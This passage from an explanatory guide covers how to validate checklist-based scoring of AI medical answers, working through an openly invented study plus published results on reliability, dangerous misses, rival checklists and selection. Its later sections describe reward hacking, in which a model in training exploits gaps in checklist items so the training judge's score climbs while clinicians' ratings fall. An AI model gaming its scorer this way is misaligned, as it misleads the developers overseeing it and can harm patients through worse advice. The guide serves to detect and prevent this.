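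If the overall score contains nothing valid beyond what the checklist measures, its correlation with the clinicians should equal the checklist's correlation with the clinicians multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. In the invented data, the two scores correlate at 0.47.

- Before correction, the expected figure is 0.67 × 0.47, or 0.31. The actual figure is 0.45, so the overall score seems to add a lot.
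- After correction, the two scores correlate at 0.47 ÷ √(0.70 × 0.40), or 0.89. The expected figure is 0.90 × 0.89, or 0.80, and the actual figure is also 0.80.

The apparent contribution came entirely from random error in the checklist scores. Combining the two scores would still cancel some of that error, but so would adding a second checklist rater.

This result depends on the reliability estimate. If the checklist's reliability were 0.80 instead of 0.70, the expected figure would be 0.70, and the overall score would seem to contain something extra after all. When the true reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. They also recommend structural equation models, which make the same kind of correction and give proper margins of error.

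In their simulations with a strongly overlapping control, detecting a modest real contribution (a partial correlation of 0.2) 80% of the time took about 200 cases if the control was perfectly reliable, 400 if its reliability was 0.80 and 2,300 if it was 0.40. Averaging several checklist raters makes the control more reliable, so a developer can learn more by doing that than by adding a few hundred outputs.

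### Counting dangerous misses

Rare dangerous answers barely affect any of these correlations. If three answers in 1,000 contain a lethal dose, a method might have a correlation of about 0.71 if it catches all three and still reach 0.68 if it misses them all, so the developer should report misses separately.

In the invented study, a miss means a rater passed an answer containing a planted error. A strict enough pass mark could avoid misses by failing nearly every answer, so the developer sets each arm's pass mark to reject 10% of the answers the clinicians considered safe. The checklist then misses more errors than the overall score does, even though the checklist has the higher correlation.

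| Planted error | Overall score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 8 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Dangerous drug combination | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Emergency not recognised | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Nearly all the errors missed with the checklist are wrong doses, because it has no item for the dose. The overall raters had the same table of dose ranges and caught 12 of the 20. Dangerous doses are rare among the 1,200 ordinary answers, so information about the dose hardly affected the correlations.

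Breaking errors down by item is also useful when the items are sound. Zhu's AI judge credited 10.4% of facts that were absent from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few items could have reduced the errors considerably.

Sixty planted errors are enough to find a large gap but not to show that a method is safe. A method that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of about 5%.

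### Would another team's checklist give the same result?

A study of one checklist can't separate the effect of using a checklist from the effect of its particular items. A second team should therefore write its own checklist without seeing the first, and the developer should repeat the analysis with the new one.

Gerek and colleagues show how much scores can depend on the choice of checklist. An AI agent independently wrote three checklists for each of 100 programming tasks, and another model used them to score solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for the same solution differed by about 0.11 on average between checklists. Scores varied about four times as much between checklists as they did when the same checklist was applied repeatedly. Yet all three sets of checklists separated working solutions from failing ones about equally well. A general conclusion about checklists can therefore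 hold across different sets of items even when the scores of individual outputs change.

Accuracy can also depend on the quality of the checklist items. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose between answers in a sample of 100 cases, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics written by a model. They were 92.0% accurate with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% accurate with the model-written ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

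In the invented study, the rival checklist has a true-score correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the overall score. The gain is smaller than the first checklist's, but it doesn't depend entirely on one team's items. The rival checklist also includes a dose item and misses only 9 of the 60 planted errors.

Asking experts to rate the original items would probably not have exposed the gap. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics in several ways and had simulated experts rate how essential each item was. Deleting items did not change the average rating much, because the remaining items were as sound as before.

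Aich and colleagues also measure how much of its score an answer keeps if it fails one essential item and passes the rest. On a checklist of ten equally weighted items, it keeps 90%. An eleventh item for the dose would therefore lower a failing answer's score only slightly if the formula added it to the total. The developer instead makes a failed dose item override the other items, then tests the new version on 60 fresh planted errors, because the old ones suggested the change. The new version misses 8 and rejects 11% of safe answers, up from 10%.

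### Does the score survive selection and training?

A score that describes existing outputs well may fail when the developer uses it to choose among them. The developer can test this without new ratings because the clinicians have already scored all four answers to each question. The developer picks the answer with the highest checklist score and looks up the clinicians' score for it.

Suppose clinicians give a randomly chosen answer an average of 5.0 out of 10, the best answer in each set of four an average of 7.0, and the checklist's picks an average of 6.3. The checklist then gains 1.3 of a possible 2.0 points, or 65%. If picks based on the average of three overall scores get 6.1, they achieve 55%. In Landesberg's main data, the AI judge achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain when picking from four answers, although its correlation of 0.47 had looked respectable.

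The test should include as many candidate answers as the developer will use in practice. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that AI judges were less accurate when picking a verified answer from among several flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed answer at a time. Some of that drop is expected, since the judge has more wrong answers it could pick, but a developer choosing among many answers faces the same problem.

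A developer can test the checklist during training by regularly scoring the model with both the training judge and a stronger one, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did every 20 steps, and looking for the point where the scores start to diverge. Constant leniency in one judge can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, because it would raise all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

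The second measure should be as independent of the training judge as possible. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge also detected the decline in medical advice but underestimated it. To find faults that no checklist item covers, a judge has to assess the answers without a rubric, as the AI panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues.

The developer in the invented study trains a model on the revised checklist and has clinicians review a sample of answers every 100 steps. The checklist score rises throughout, from 60% to 84%. The clinicians' average rating rises from 5.0 to 6.1 by step 200, then falls to 5.6 by step 300.

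The developer should keep the revised checklist for rating answers and for choosing among a few candidates, because it measures quality more closely than overall scores do, even when the overall scores come from a panel that costs as much. Training should stop at about step 200, and the clinicians should say what got worse after that so that the next version can include it. Giving every answer an overall score isn't worth the cost here, but regular overall reviews of a sample are, because the original checklist looked excellent even though it missed 19 of 20 dangerous doses.

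Other results would call for other decisions:

| Pattern of results | What it implies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The true-score correlation rises, and the checklist beats overall raters at equal cost | The checklist brings ratings closer to quality | Keep the checklist |
| Validity rises only as much as reliability predicts, and averaged overall scores do as well at equal cost | The checklist mainly removes random error | Add raters, unless the checklist is cheaper |
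| Agreement rises, but validity rises less than predicted or falls | Raters share an incomplete or misleading set of items | Add or rewrite items, then retest |
| Misses cluster in one type of error | An item is missing or has too little weight | Add the item, and let serious failures override the total |
| The overall score still predicts the standard after correction for unreliability, or catches dangers that fit no item | The checklist loses valid judgment | Keep an overall score beside it, from separate raters |
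| The result reverses with a rival checklist | The items matter more than the format | Use the better list, and draw no general conclusion about checklists |
| The checklist score rises in training while the standard falls | The model is exploiting gaps in the items or errors in the scoring | Stop at the peak, and fix the items or the judge |
| The standard is unreliable, or the margins of error are wide | The study can't tell the methods apart | Improve the standard before changing the checklist |
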